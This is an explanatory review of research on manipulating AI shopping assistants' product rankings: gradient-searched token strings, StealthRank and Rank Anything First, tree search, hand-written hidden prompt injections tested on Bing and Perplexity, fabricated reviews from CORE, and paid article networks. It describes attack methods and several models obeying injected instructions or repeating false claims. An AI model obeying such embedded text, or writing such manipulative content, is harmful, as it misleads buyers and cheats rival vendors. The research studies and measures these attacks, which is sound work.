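The technique is older than generative engine optimization. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used it to find out what language models know. In one test, the researchers searched for words that, added to a film review, would help a model classify the review as positive or negative. The words made little sense to a reader, but one model reached 91% accuracy with them, compared with 85% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues used a related method, greedy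 coordinate gradient, to get models to answer harmful requests they would normally refuse. Kumar and Lakkaraju used the same algorithm to get models to recommend a product. They started from a row of asterisks and ran 2,000 rounds of replacements for each target.

### Results with the products in a fixed order

ColdBrew Master went from not being recommended to first place within 100 rounds. Kumar and Lakkaraju then ran the model 200 times with the finished sequence and 200 times without it, keeping the ten records in the same order. ColdBrew Master came first in most runs with the sequence and rarely appeared without it.

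QuickBrew Express took longer to reach first place. It slipped down the list for a few rounds before rising to the top within 1,000 rounds. It often came first with the sequence, which it never did in the 200 runs without one.

In one sample answer, Llama 2 put ColdBrew Master first and described it as relatively inexpensive. It recommended a $349 machine third and left out a $29 French press. Either the sequence disrupted the whole answer, or Llama 2 was bad at picking affordable products even without it. The answer opened with a polite sentence before the list, so the sequence worked even though it didn't produce the exact opening it was optimized to produce.

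### What happened when the order changed

A real assistant won't always list the same products in the same order. Kumar and Lakkaraju therefore shuffled the ten records in each of 200 further tests and ran the model on each order with and without the sequence. With the sequence, ColdBrew Master ranked higher in about 40% of the tests, the same in about 60%, and lower in a tiny fraction. For QuickBrew Express, the sequence was about as likely to lower the rank as to raise it, so it had no net benefit.

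The search had tuned each sequence to one exact prompt. How a model processes a token depends on the text before it, so the same string can have a different effect when other records come first. The search tested only one order of records, so nothing in it favored tokens that would also work in other orders.

The two products probably fared differently because of where they started. ColdBrew Master was usually missing from the answer, so a failed sequence could hardly make its position worse. QuickBrew Express usually came second, so it could rise only one place but fall many. The percentages count only the direction of each change, so a move from absent to first counts the same as a move up by one place. The 40% is therefore not the share of tests in which ColdBrew Master came first.

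Kumar and Lakkaraju then repeated the search with a new random order in every round. A replacement that worked in only one order would tend to raise the loss in later rounds, and the search could replace it again. The new sequences helped both products much more often in shuffled tests. They almost never hurt ColdBrew Master, and they hurt QuickBrew Express much less often than before. Ten products can appear in about 3.6 million orders, and the search used at most 2,000 of them, so the sequences must have worked in many orders that the search had not tried.

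These results are now mainly of historical interest. They come from tests of two products in one invented catalogue, using one question and a model several generations older than those in current assistants. They showed that text with no apparent meaning could change which product a model recommended, and later researchers tested their own methods on the same catalogue.

### StealthRank

An unreadable string on a product page is easy to notice. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, tried to find sequences that would raise a product's rank and still pass for ordinary text. Their objective adds up three terms, and lower totals are better:

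- a ranking term, which falls as the model becomes more likely to put the target first (weight 50)
- a fluency term, which falls as the added text gets closer to what the model itself would write next (weight 1)
- a penalty for promotional words and phrases from a fixed list, such as "top choice" (weight 5)

The search also differs in that it keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position in the sequence, instead of replacing one token at a time. It uses the gradient to adjust all the scores and adds random noise to avoid settling too early on a mediocre sequence. The noise shrinks over 2,000 rounds. At the end, the program picks the highest-scoring token at each position.

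Tang and colleagues tested StealthRank on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Vicuna, Mistral and DeepSeek. On Kumar and Lakkaraju's set of ten coffee machines, ten cameras and ten books, the products StealthRank promoted had an average position between 1.46 and 2.50, depending on the model. Products promoted with the older strategic text sequences averaged between 3.5 and 5.8. StealthRank also did better than the older method on a second set, with lists of eight products. Its lead over the other comparison method, which searches by querying the system, was less consistent, and on Vicuna that method did slightly better on both sets.

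The StealthRank paper measures fluency by perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds text harder to predict. A perplexity of 50 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. StealthRank's text scored between 51 and 110 on the first set, while the older sequences scored between about 2,400 and 143,000. In 183 side-by-side judgments, people found StealthRank's text more fluent, more persuasive and less manipulative than the older sequences. Those sequences were easy to beat, however, and some of the StealthRank text that the paper prints is still visibly garbled.

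Tang and colleagues also tested a version without the penalty for promotional phrases and with more weight on fluency, using coffee machines and Llama 3.1. It did at least as well on rank and fluency, but 88% of the texts that reached first place contained banned words, compared with 6% for the full method. Apparently, the easiest way to reach first place with fluent text was to come close to asking for it openly.

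The results were also fragile. In one case, a text had put a camera in first place, but when the search replaced the word "a" with "user", the model no longer mentioned the camera.

### Rank Anything First

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, took a different approach to readability. Their method, Rank Anything First, writes the added text from left to right and settles on each token before moving to the next:

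1. It uses gradients to shortlist 512 tokens that look promising for both rank and readability.
2. It runs the model to get the exact ranking loss and readability loss of each candidate.
3. It combines the two losses and picks a token at random, with better tokens more likely.
4. It repeats these steps until its choice for that position settles, then starts on the next position.

The ranking loss is nearly the same as Kumar and Lakkaraju's, but averaged over the tokens of the product's name. The readability loss is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model itself would have written the candidate token next. The weight on readability depends on how predictable the next token is:

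readability weight = β × (H_max − H) ÷ H_max

H is the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures its uncertainty, and H_max is the maximum possible entropy. Xing and colleagues set β to 2. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, H_max is ln 128,000, or 11.76. If only two tokens were plausible, and equally likely, H would be 0.69 and the weight would be 1.88. If 1,000 tokens were equally likely, H would be 6.91 and the weight would fall to 0.83. The method therefore favors natural wording where a strange word would stand out, and gives relatively more weight to rank where many words would fit.

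Xing and colleagues used the same four open models and the same coffee machines, cameras and books, with ten random seeds and a new product order in every run. The target product's average position ranged from 2.36 for coffee machines to 5.33 for books, both on DeepSeek. If each of ten products takes a turn as the target and the model always ranks all ten, the average position without any added text is 5.5. On DeepSeek, the method therefore moved coffee machines up about three places and had little effect on books.

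Dropping either part of the objective made the results worse. On Llama 3.1, the full method reached an average position of 3.69. Optimizing for readability alone gave 5.81, so adding fluent text does not help by itself. Optimizing for ranking alone gave 5.01, even though the search no longer had to balance ranking against readability. Xing and colleagues suggest that without the readability loss, the shortlist changed so much between steps that the search had trouble converging.

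The method typically failed in one of two ways. Sometimes the text read naturally but didn't raise the product's rank. Other times, the search produced nearly the same stock phrases for different products, such as "stainless steel body", and a shop could catch this by looking for repeated wording across listings.

Readable text can also mislead buyers, because neither loss measures whether it is true. In one published sample, the text that put a novel in first place included the claim that the novel had won the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction. A buyer would probably ignore an unreadable string but could easily believe an invented prize.

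### Why the two papers disagree about StealthRank

Xing and colleagues also ran StealthRank and the older sequences, and got much worse results than Tang and colleagues had. The table shows average positions (1 is best) in lists of ten on Llama 3.1.

| Method and source of the measurement | Books | Cameras | Coffee machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealthRank, Tang and colleagues | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
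| StealthRank, Xing and colleagues | 6.68 | 5.20 | 7.34 |
| Strategic text sequences, Tang and colleagues | 4.4 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Strategic text sequences, Xing and colleagues | 6.70 | 6.83 | 5.85 |
| Rank Anything First, Xing and colleagues | 4.43 | 3.37 | 3.26 |

Xing and colleagues say that earlier tests always placed the target last in the list, and that they shuffled the products to remove this bias. But Tang and colleagues say they also placed the target at random when they evaluated their texts, so product order may not explain the gap.

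Selection could explain part of it, since Tang and colleagues describe keeping the text that ranked best after each round. When one word can move a product from first place out of the ranking, the best of many attempts may owe its rank partly to luck and could do worse in a fresh test. In an example from Xing and colleagues, StealthRank's text for a book ranked seventh at the start of the search, first after 299 rounds and ninth after 999. They argue that much of the benefit disappears when the method converts its scores into actual tokens.

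A third group, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), also found that the results depended heavily on the test. *GEO-Bench*, their benchmark of ranking-manipulation methods, scored the same StealthRank texts twice on these products. The average gain was about four places under StealthRank's own test script and about a quarter of a place under GEO-Bench's. The positions in the first row of the table are therefore probably a poor guide to what a vendor would achieve elsewhere.

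### What a real vendor would lack

All three methods calculate gradients from the model's weights. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude don't publish the weights of their main models, and *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calls access to weights unrealistic for real assistants. A vendor could instead optimize a sequence on an open model and hope that it also works on a closed one. Kumar and Lakkaraju mention this possibility, and the documentation for their code (copied on the software index Ecosyste.ms) describes a mode for optimizing on Llama and Vicuna and testing on GPT-3.5. Their paper reports tests only on Llama 2.

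Later attempts at transfer have had mixed results. Xing and colleagues optimized texts for cameras on Llama 3.1, where the average position was 3.37, and then tried them on other models. The texts did about as well on Vicuna (3.32) and Mistral (3.49), and somewhat worse on DeepSeek (3.92). On OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the average position was 5.76, slightly worse than the 5.5 they assume for products with no added text, so the result gives no evidence that the texts helped. Xing and colleagues call this partially effective because StealthRank did slightly worse, at 5.95.

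Jin and colleagues tested strategic text sequences from Llama 3.1 on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3, using home and kitchen products. They report strong transfer but "limited absolute gains". They also showed an open model a few examples of the target assistant's rankings, to make it behave more like that assistant, before running a gradient search on it. The resulting sequences did about as well as the ordinary ones, so this step seems to have added little.

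Even with the weights, a vendor would not know the prompt. Kumar and Lakkaraju's optimization used the instructions to the model, the buyer's exact question and all nine rival records. A real vendor sees none of this in advance, and the question and the rivals change from one request to the next. Shuffling the records during optimization accounts only for changes in their order. Nimase and colleagues found that methods using such sequences were the weakest they compared when the deployed prompt was unknown. A vendor could optimize against many prompts at once, much as Kumar and Lakkaraju did with different orderings of the products, but it would have to guess which prompts to include.

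Like most of the rewriting experiments, these tests skip retrieval. Kumar and Lakkaraju state that they assume the assistant retrieves the target, and the tests of StealthRank and Rank Anything First started from a fixed list that already included it. A sequence also has to reach the model intact, and an assistant that shortens or summarises a page first could remove or change some of the tokens. Even a small change might cancel the effect, given how much a single word could matter to StealthRank's text.

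## Finding winning text by trial, and addressing instructions to the model

A vendor without the model's weights can still publish text, read the assistant's answer and try again. Researchers call this black-box access. It rules out gradient searches on the assistant's own model, but a second language model can write the attempts and use the results to improve later ones.

A search of this kind keeps whatever raises the target, so it can produce either persuasion or injected instructions. Persuasion gives the model reasons, true or false, to prefer the product. An injected instruction tells the model what to recommend, with or without a reason. Security researchers call the use of such instructions indirect prompt injection, because the command reaches the model through a document instead of from the user. It works because a model receives the buyer's request and the vendors' pages as one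 stream of text and does not reliably tell commands from data.

Martinez argues that an edit is not manipulative just because its writer wants visibility. He would judge it by whether the text is true, preserves the page's meaning, discloses what it is and avoids hidden instructions, so a false boast in ordinary prose would also count as manipulative.

### How tree search works

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, adapted a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which other researchers had developed to get models to produce harmful content. One language model, the attacker, writes text to go at the top of the target's page. Another model, the ranker, reads that page together with its rivals' pages and recommends products. Each round has three steps:

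1. For each surviving draft, the attacker reads the history of earlier attempts and their scores, reasons about possible improvements, and writes several new drafts.
2. The ranker answers the buyer's question twice with each new draft in place, and the program averages the target's score.
3. The program keeps the drafts with the highest scores and discards the rest.

The drafts form a tree, and discarding the weak ones limits its growth. If the program keeps five drafts and the attacker writes three successors to each, a round produces 15 new drafts and requires 30 answers from the ranker.

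The score depends on the order in which the answer mentions the products. With eight products, the first one mentioned gets 8 points, the second gets 7, and so on down to 1. A product the answer leaves out gets 0. The search stops early if a draft averages more than 7 points, which means the target came first in both answers, or first in one and second in the other. With only two answers per draft, a mediocre draft could pass this test by luck. Pfrommer and colleagues used two to save money, and a company promoting a single product could afford many more.

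This kind of search works better when the goal is a higher rank than when it is harmful content, because a program can read off a product's position. Whether an answer is harmful has to be judged by a person or another model.

### What decides a ranking without manipulation

Pfrommer and colleagues collected 1,147 pages from manufacturers' websites, covering 50 kinds of product in personal care, electronics, appliances, home improvement and gardening. Their experiments used eight pages for each kind of product, each from a different brand.

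Before trying to manipulate the rankings, the researchers measured what normally affects them. A product might rank first because the model knows the brand, because its page is convincing, or because the page comes early in the context. To separate the effect of the name from that of the page, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each page to be about each of the other seven products, changing the names but keeping the structure. They then gave the rankers many random pairings of names and pages, in random order.

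They measured each factor's influence with an F-statistic, which compares how much scores differ between groups with how much they vary within each group. If the page made no difference to products' average scores, the value for pages would be about 1. A large value means the page makes a large difference.

The results depended on the model and on the kind of product. Product names strongly influenced GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B, while page text had very little effect on GPT-4 Turbo in most categories. Tablets were a partial exception. Samsung's tablet ranked high with every page except the one written for a CHUWI tablet, and that page did badly under almost any name. Position affected every model, generally in favour of pages that came early. The effect was strongest for the open model Mixtral 8x22, with a median F-statistic of about 127.

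In these results, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to rank most products by reputation, which would discourage a little-known vendor from rewriting its page for the model. But the model was easy to manipulate.

### What tree search achieved

For each of the 50 kinds of product, Pfrommer and colleagues tried to promote the product with the lowest average score (the target). The table shows the target's gain in points and as a share of the largest possible gain. One point equals one place in the list if the answer mentions every product.

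| Ranker | Average gain in points | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
| Perplexity's Sonar Large Online | 2.89 | 54% |

On GPT-4 Turbo, this amounts to a rise from about seventh place to about second. The CHUWI tablet went from usually ranking in the bottom half to consistently ranking first. GPT-4 Turbo was also easier to manipulate than GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it is newer and more capable.

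GPT-4 Turbo gave little weight to what pages said about their products, but it often followed instructions in the added text. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may make it respond to anything that looks like an instruction, wherever it appears. If so, an injected instruction can influence a model even when ordinary persuasion has little effect on it.

The last row of the table comes from a live service, Perplexity's Sonar Large Online, a model with access to the web. Pfrommer and colleagues used it because they could not automate queries to Perplexity's full search tool. They put altered copies of the product pages on their own server, gave each one a random address so that the address could not affect the ranking, and told the model to read those pages. They reused the text that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo rather than searching for new text against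 Sonar, and repeated it 15 times throughout each page in case Perplexity loaded only part of it.

On average, the target rose almost three places, from about sixth to between third and fourth. The text therefore still worked after a change of model and whatever processing Perplexity applied to the pages. But the test did not cover retrieval, because the researchers supplied the page addresses. Pfrommer and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that the added text did not greatly change the numerical representations that many search systems use to match pages with queries, but they did not test a full search.

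### Injected instructions on Bing and Perplexity

For *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) wrote injected instructions by hand and tested them on live search services. They published 50 web pages about invented cameras, books and news stories, some with hidden instructions in tiny white type, and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity for recommendations. The new pages would never have appeared in an ordinary search, so in most of their questions the researchers told the assistant to look on their website.

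In one test with two similar invented cameras, Bing always recommended both when neither page contained an injected instruction. When one page did, Bing recommended that page's camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Bing had already been recommending the promoted camera every time, so the advantage must have come entirely from recommending the other camera less often, at most 40% of the time.

The researchers also tested their invented cameras against real ones from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. Bing recommended an invented camera 34.0% of the time without an injected instruction and 59.4% of the time with one. It recommended the real cameras 57.9% of the time. An injected instruction could make up for a camera's lack of reputation, at least when the buyer asked about the unknown camera by name.

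In the rise from 34.0% to 59.4%, the lower figure may already reflect competition from attackers. The sample question for this test lists three real cameras and four invented ones, which matches a setup in which three of the invented cameras carried instructions and the fourth did not. If the figures come from that setup, 34.0% is the rate for a page without instructions competing with three attackers, and the rate with no attackers could be higher.

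To test a more natural search, Nestaas and colleagues added a footnote to their research group's GitHub page. In it, they falsely claimed that the page was the only reliable source about the group and told the model to repeat the claim. They then asked about the group without naming a website. Perplexity, tested with three models, read the page in 23 of 30 runs and repeated the claim each time. With Claude 3 Opus, it sometimes also warned that the group's official website could not be trusted. Bing repeated a similar claim in all five runs. However, the page already ranked near the top for this question, an advantage few vendors start with.

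A vendor's page may not need to rank quite so high for a model to read it. When the researchers asked Bing Copilot about popular topics, half of its searches included at least one page from outside the top ten of Bing's ordinary results. Copilot read these pages, though a buyer probably would not have scrolled down to them.

An instruction can also promote a page on another site. In a test with invented news sites, one site contained an instruction for Bing to cite only another site. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for instructions that promoted a camera from its own page. In 80% of the successful cases, Bing did not mention the page with the instruction, so a vendor could benefit from an attack and plausibly deny involvement.

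### When persuasion was enough

Nestaas and colleagues found that explicit instructions worked best on the search services, but greeting the assistant by name and praising the product was sometimes enough. Wording that closely matched the buyer's request also helped. When the buyer asked for the best camera and the injected text called the product the best camera to buy, that product was the only camera in the answer 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% for other wordings of the request.

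The researchers also tested plugins, outside tools that a model can call to fetch information such as news or flight times. The model decides which plugin to use by reading their developers' descriptions. Manipulating a plugin's description made the model up to 7.2 times as likely to choose it as to choose a comparable competitor. In some tests, the model went from choosing the plugin for 0% of requests to choosing it for over 90%.

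Mild advertising did not have this effect. A news plugin that claimed to be the best source on the internet did no better than plugins with plain descriptions. Extreme claims worked, including accusations that the developers of rival plugins had taken part in serious crimes. Nestaas and colleagues count this as manipulation without an explicit instruction. But their printed example also tells the model which plugin to use, so it doesn't show how well the false claims would have worked alone.

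A filter meant to stop manipulation can look for commands in a web page, but persuasive text is harder to catch because the filter cannot easily check whether a phone is the best and cheapest on sale. Matching a page to buyers' likely searches is also normal practice in search engine optimization, and Nestaas and colleagues see no obvious point at which it becomes an attack.

### Several vendors attacking at once

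An injected instruction to recommend only one product can't work for two competitors at once. Nestaas and colleagues tested what happens when vendors try it anyway. They gave Bing four competing cameras and Perplexity four competing books, and varied how many pages carried instructions.

A vendor did better by attacking than by leaving its page alone, however many rivals were already attacking. But as more vendors attacked, the assistants came to recommend all of the products less often than when nobody attacked. Nestaas and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had all held back. How much the vendors lost depended on the model. Claude 3 Opus, running on Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when it found several attacks.

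The vendors could all lose because an assistant can name fewer products. A measure such as position-adjusted word count would not have shown this, since its shares always add up to 100%.

The plugin tests had a similar outcome. Claude 3 Opus normally chose a neutral plugin that collected news from several providers. A single attacking provider could get Claude to choose its plugin instead, but when several attacked, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral plugin and could call several plugins at once. Each provider always gained by attacking, but when several did, they received fewer calls on average.

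These experiments fixed the number of attackers in advance, so they could not show whether vendors would learn to hold back. Real vendors often face the same rivals for years, and later researchers have modelled this competition as a repeated game. The vendors in these tests also used similar instructions, and one with a better-written instruction might do better than its rivals even when everyone attacks.

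### CORE and text that imitates reasoning or reviews

Instructions addressed to the model are fairly easy to spot if someone reads the page. Jin and colleagues tried to get similar results with text that looks like ordinary product content. Their system, CORE, can add three kinds of text to a product's listing:

- a string of characters from a gradient search on an open model
- a passage of reasoning that compares the product with its rivals and concludes in its favour
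- a review in the past tense, as if by a customer who had bought the product and compared it with the alternatives

Writing the reasoning and reviews requires only black-box access. A language model reads the buyer's query and all the candidate products, then drafts an explanation of why a buyer might rank the target first. The program adds the draft to the target's listing, asks the assistant's model for a ranking, and measures how close that ranking is to the desired one. If it isn't close enough, a language model revises the draft and the program tries again. Unlike tree search, this process improves one draft at a time.

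Both kinds take the form of persuasion, since they argue for the product instead of telling the model what to do. Jin and colleagues based them on research suggesting that step-by-step reasoning strongly shapes a model's decisions. A listing that contains such reasoning gives the model an argument it can use.

To test the system, the researchers built ProductBench, which has 200 Amazon products in each of 15 categories. They searched Amazon for each product, collected the top ten results, and always used the tenth as the target. Without added text, the target never reached the top five, because the models mostly kept Amazon's order.

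With the best strategy, the target reached the top five in 91.4% of tests, the top three in 86.6% and first place in 80.3%, averaged over GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. The table shows how often each kind of text put a home or kitchen product first.

| Added text | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized string | 33.0% | 31.0% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
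| Reasoning | 81.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
| Review | 79.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 78.5% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o and Claude respond more to reasoning, and Gemini and Grok more to reviews. This pattern varies by product. For groceries, GPT-4o ranked the target first 84.0% of the time with a review and 81.0% with reasoning.

Reviews were also harder to detect by their style than the strings were. The reviews' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model, was close to that of ordinary listings, which was about 30. The strings scored between 1,000 and 2,000.

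*Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026), a study of whether injected text survives retrieval, links CORE's reasoning and review styles to "query stuffing". Text in these styles may therefore succeed partly by repeating what the buyer asked for. Close matches with the request also helped Nestaas and colleagues.

### Why CORE's success rates are hard to apply

A vendor using CORE should not expect to reach first place 80% of the time. It optimizes each text for one query and one list of ten products. As with token sequences, a vendor would not know the exact query or list in advance, and the tests skip retrieval.

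Putting the target last leaves room for a large gain and, as with ColdBrew Master in the coffee-machine experiment, almost no room for a loss. The end of the list might also be a good place for text meant to influence a model. In the news test on Bing, instructions worked most often when they were on the last page the model read, though Perplexity did not show this pattern consistently. Tests with the target in other positions would show how much of CORE's success depends on the target's starting position.

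Jin and colleagues also compared CORE with Pfrommer and colleagues' tree search. On GPT-4o, text from tree search put home and kitchen products first in 34.0% of tests, compared with 81.0% for CORE's reasoning. But Jin and colleagues developed the tree-search text on Llama 3.1 and then transferred it to GPT-4o, while CORE revised its reasoning using GPT-4o's rankings. The gap could be due as much to this difference in access as to the kind of text.

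A language model wrote the reviews, and nobody had bought the products. *CORE Explained*, a guide from the researchers' laboratory at the University of Illinois, calls this kind of text "review-style supporting evidence", but invented purchases are not evidence. A vendor could write honest text in the same style using real customers' comparisons, but those customers might not prefer the target product, and the success rates come from reviews that always favored it.

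The laboratory may also have a commercial interest in these results. Its University of Illinois project page links to TopCited.AI, a GEO platform built from this line of work.

### Whether newer models still follow injected instructions

The models that Pfrommer and Nestaas tested date from 2024 or earlier, and companies have since trained newer ones to resist injected instructions. Vendors still use such instructions, and some have hidden them behind buttons on their websites. *The Injection Paradox* (Paeng, 2026) tested seven models on a shopping task and found that the effect of injected instructions now depends heavily on which company made the model.

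Paeng gave each model 40 Korean-language documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands and asked for a ranking. The target was a product by Edifier, which had four documents in the collection. He altered only one of the four and measured how often the target ranked in the top two.

In the persuasion condition, the altered document contained an emotional story about using the earbuds, a description of them as the latest in 2026, and an unfounded claim that they were number one. It contained no instruction to the model. In another condition, he added a hidden instruction and made the document about three times as long. The last column of the table combines all of these changes and adds a sensational opening.

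| Model | Original documents | Persuasion only | Instruction and longer text | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 52% | 67% |
| GPT-5-nano | 32% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 44% | 88% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 50% | 82% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 24% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 4% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 14% | 0% |

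All four OpenAI models recommended the target much more often when its document contained an instruction. Some of the increase may have come from the document also being longer. On GPT-4o-mini, the instruction alone raised the rate to 40%, while the instruction and longer text together raised it to 52%.

The instruction backfired on the two larger Claude models. Even without the extra length, it cut the target's rate from 54% to 8% on Opus and from 26% to 8% on Sonnet. Haiku's rate barely changed, at 12% compared with 14%. A longer document made of genuine Edifier reviews slightly raised the rate on both Opus and Sonnet, so extra length does not explain the drop.

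Persuasion raised the target's rate on every model, although the increases on GPT-4o-mini and Opus were small enough to be due to chance. Persuasion would therefore be less risky than an injected instruction for a vendor that doesn't know which model a buyer uses. But Paeng's persuasive text included a false ranking, so the experiment doesn't show that honest advertising would do as well.

The penalty also extended beyond the altered document. When Paeng replaced it with a review of a different brand, Opus still put Edifier in the top two 28% of the time, based on the other three documents. With all the manipulations in place, the rate was 0% in 50 runs, even though those three documents had not changed. Opus did not seem to discount the whole collection, because an attack in a document about Apple's earbuds had no significant effect on Edifier.

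A buyer would have seen no sign of this, since Opus never refused to answer and just recommended other brands. In a further test, Paeng had Opus state whether each document contained an injection before ranking the products. Opus detected the injection every time, and in 96% of runs it wrote that it would judge the products on their merits. Yet it put the target in the top two in only 4% of runs, compared with 72% when it reasoned step by step about documents with no injection.

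Paeng attributes the penalty to Anthropic's safety training. That is plausible, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's models differ in many other ways, and Haiku was not affected like the larger Claude models. The effect also varied by brand. With all the manipulations combined, the rate on Opus fell by 34 percentage points for Apple's earbuds and 14 for Samsung's, though the smaller fall could have been due to chance. The study used one kind of product and a fixed set of documents, with only 50 runs per condition for most models.

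If the effect also occurs elsewhere, a vendor could use it against a competitor by planting an obvious injection in an article about the competitor's product. Paeng raises this possibility but did not test it on a live service. The competitor's own pages would be unchanged, so the competitor might never find out why the assistant had stopped recommending its product.

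## Paid articles on other websites and what they achieve

Assistants also read pages the vendor does not own, such as news sites, blogs and reviews. A vendor can pay for a promotional article on such a site, called a placement, and agencies now sell placements as a way to appear in assistants' answers.

Evan Bailyn, who runs the agency First Page Sage, described his method in the column that Mint carried. Many of his clients are little-known companies with specialized products, such as hot tubs or industrial fittings. To get a client's hot tub recommended to buyers with sciatica, his agency puts a phrase such as "highest-rated for sciatica" next to the client's name on at least ten websites. Other clients of the agency usually own these sites, so the sources look independent even though the agency placed the praise on all of them. One client wanted ChatGPT to say that it was not based in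 China, but Bailyn could not manage this because major news outlets had already reported where the company came from.

In China, vendors can buy GEO services on ordinary shopping sites such as Taobao. A three-month subscription costs between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765), according to China Media Project (2026), a research group that follows Chinese media.

A client pays an agency to write articles that rank products in the client's category and put the client at or near the top. The agency publishes them through its accounts on platforms where almost anyone can post. When a buyer asks an assistant which product to choose, the assistant searches the web, finds some of the articles and may repeat their claims. The buyer sees an answer with several sources and has no easy way to tell that one company paid for them.

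### How researchers mapped one network

In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced this chain from the accounts that publish the articles to the assistants that cite them. (They are a different group from the StealthRank researchers.) They studied three Chinese platforms: Bilibili, a video site that also hosts articles; Baijiahao, owned by the search company Baidu; and 360kuai, owned by Baidu's competitor Qihoo 360.

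A placement looks like any other article, so the researchers first needed some that they knew to be paid. They invented a company and ordered two articles about it from a GEO agency. One account on Bilibili and one on 360kuai published the articles, and the search started from these accounts:

1. They collected an account's past articles and had a language model pick out the brands that the articles promoted.
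2. They kept brand names that were specific and that ordinary writers rarely mention.
3. They searched the platforms for each name and listed every account that had used it in a title.
4. They accepted an account into the network if it had published since the start of 2025 and showed at least one sign of coordination. It might have promoted two or more clients, shared a title with another account promoting the same client, or posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
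5. They went back to the first step with the newly accepted accounts, and stopped when searches turned up few new ones.

This produced 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues collected the articles of 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets, which left 1,985 to analyze. They estimate that these accounts published 466,357 placements between January 2019 and October 2026.

The researchers ordered two of the articles themselves and had to infer which of the others were paid. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. For the rest, the researchers relied on the wording of the title, a text classifier or the account's history. A person who checked 153 of the Bilibili articles agreed with 89% of the labels.

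The rule for accepting accounts is harder to judge. A person checked 72 Bilibili accounts without seeing the signs of coordination, and found that 65 belonged to the network and seven were ordinary. The rule had also accepted 65 accounts, of which 60 belonged to the network, a precision of 92%. Accepting all 72 would have given 90%. The rule wrongly accepted five of the seven ordinary accounts. A genuine reviewer who wrote about two of the clients could probably meet its conditions.

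The search also missed some accounts. Tang and colleagues estimate that it found about 66% of the Bilibili accounts that could be found by searching for brand names. The network could therefore be larger or smaller than the totals suggest, but the evidence for coordination does not depend on the exact count.

### What the accounts publish

Most of the clients sell ordinary products and services. Among placements for smaller brands, 36% promoted consumer goods, 17% health products, 14% financial services, 13% beauty products and 13% education. In earlier studies of Chinese search spam, most of the content promoted gambling, counterfeit goods and other illicit trade.

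The network's accounts on Bilibili had a median of 9 followers, compared with 913 for 11 genuine news outlets there. Its accounts on Baijiahao had a median in the thousands. One Bilibili account with a news-style name had 3 followers and had published 915 articles for 44 clients, but Metaso, a Chinese AI search engine, still cited it in an answer about private hospitals.

Tang and colleagues call a placement a listicle if its title ranks or recommends several products, or asks which brand to choose. In their main group of Bilibili accounts, which excludes those that mostly publish car makers' press releases, listicles rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025, while Chinese assistants were adding web search. New accounts produced most of the increase. Accounts that joined in 2025 published half of that year's placements, and 79% of those were listicles. Among the 211 accounts active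 in both years, the median listicle share rose only from 7% to 10%, so agencies seem to have opened new accounts for listicles and left the old ones much as they were.

The titles resemble the questions that buyers ask. Of the listicle titles from 2026, 63% indicated a ranking, 51% included the year, 50% repeated the search keyword and 27% used a superlative. This fits research findings that ChatGPT sometimes adds "best" to its own queries and that models tend to cite recent reviews ahead of old ones. The agencies may have arrived at these titles by trial and error or carried over habits from search engine optimization.

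Accounts promoting the same client also tend to publish in the same weeks. For a typical small client on Bilibili, accounts overlapped with at least one other in 61.5% of their active weeks, compared with 29.4% when the researchers shifted each account's schedule at random. Articles also move quickly between platforms. In 1,394 cases, a Bilibili placement reappeared on Baijiahao under the same title, about half the time within an hour. One template, a top ten of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. An assistant that retrieves three of these articles could easily count them as three separate opinions.

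### What nine assistants did with the articles

In October 2026, Tang and colleagues put nine buyers' questions to nine assistants, in most cases three times each. They took the questions from topics that the network's articles cover, such as which brands of road bike are best. They could retrieve 1,580 of the pages that the assistants cited, and they used three definitions to decide which of these came from the network:

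- strict: a network account wrote the page
- extended: the page meets the strict definition, closely matches the title of a network article for the same client, or has a network account's name in its byline
- broad: the page meets the extended definition, or names the client anywhere in its title or text

The network's share was 4.5% under the strict definition, 7.2% under the extended one and 20% under the broad one. The strict definition misses copies on other websites and the broad one includes genuine news stories and reviews, so the true share is probably between the two. It would probably be lower for other shopping questions, because the researchers chose questions that the network was targeting.

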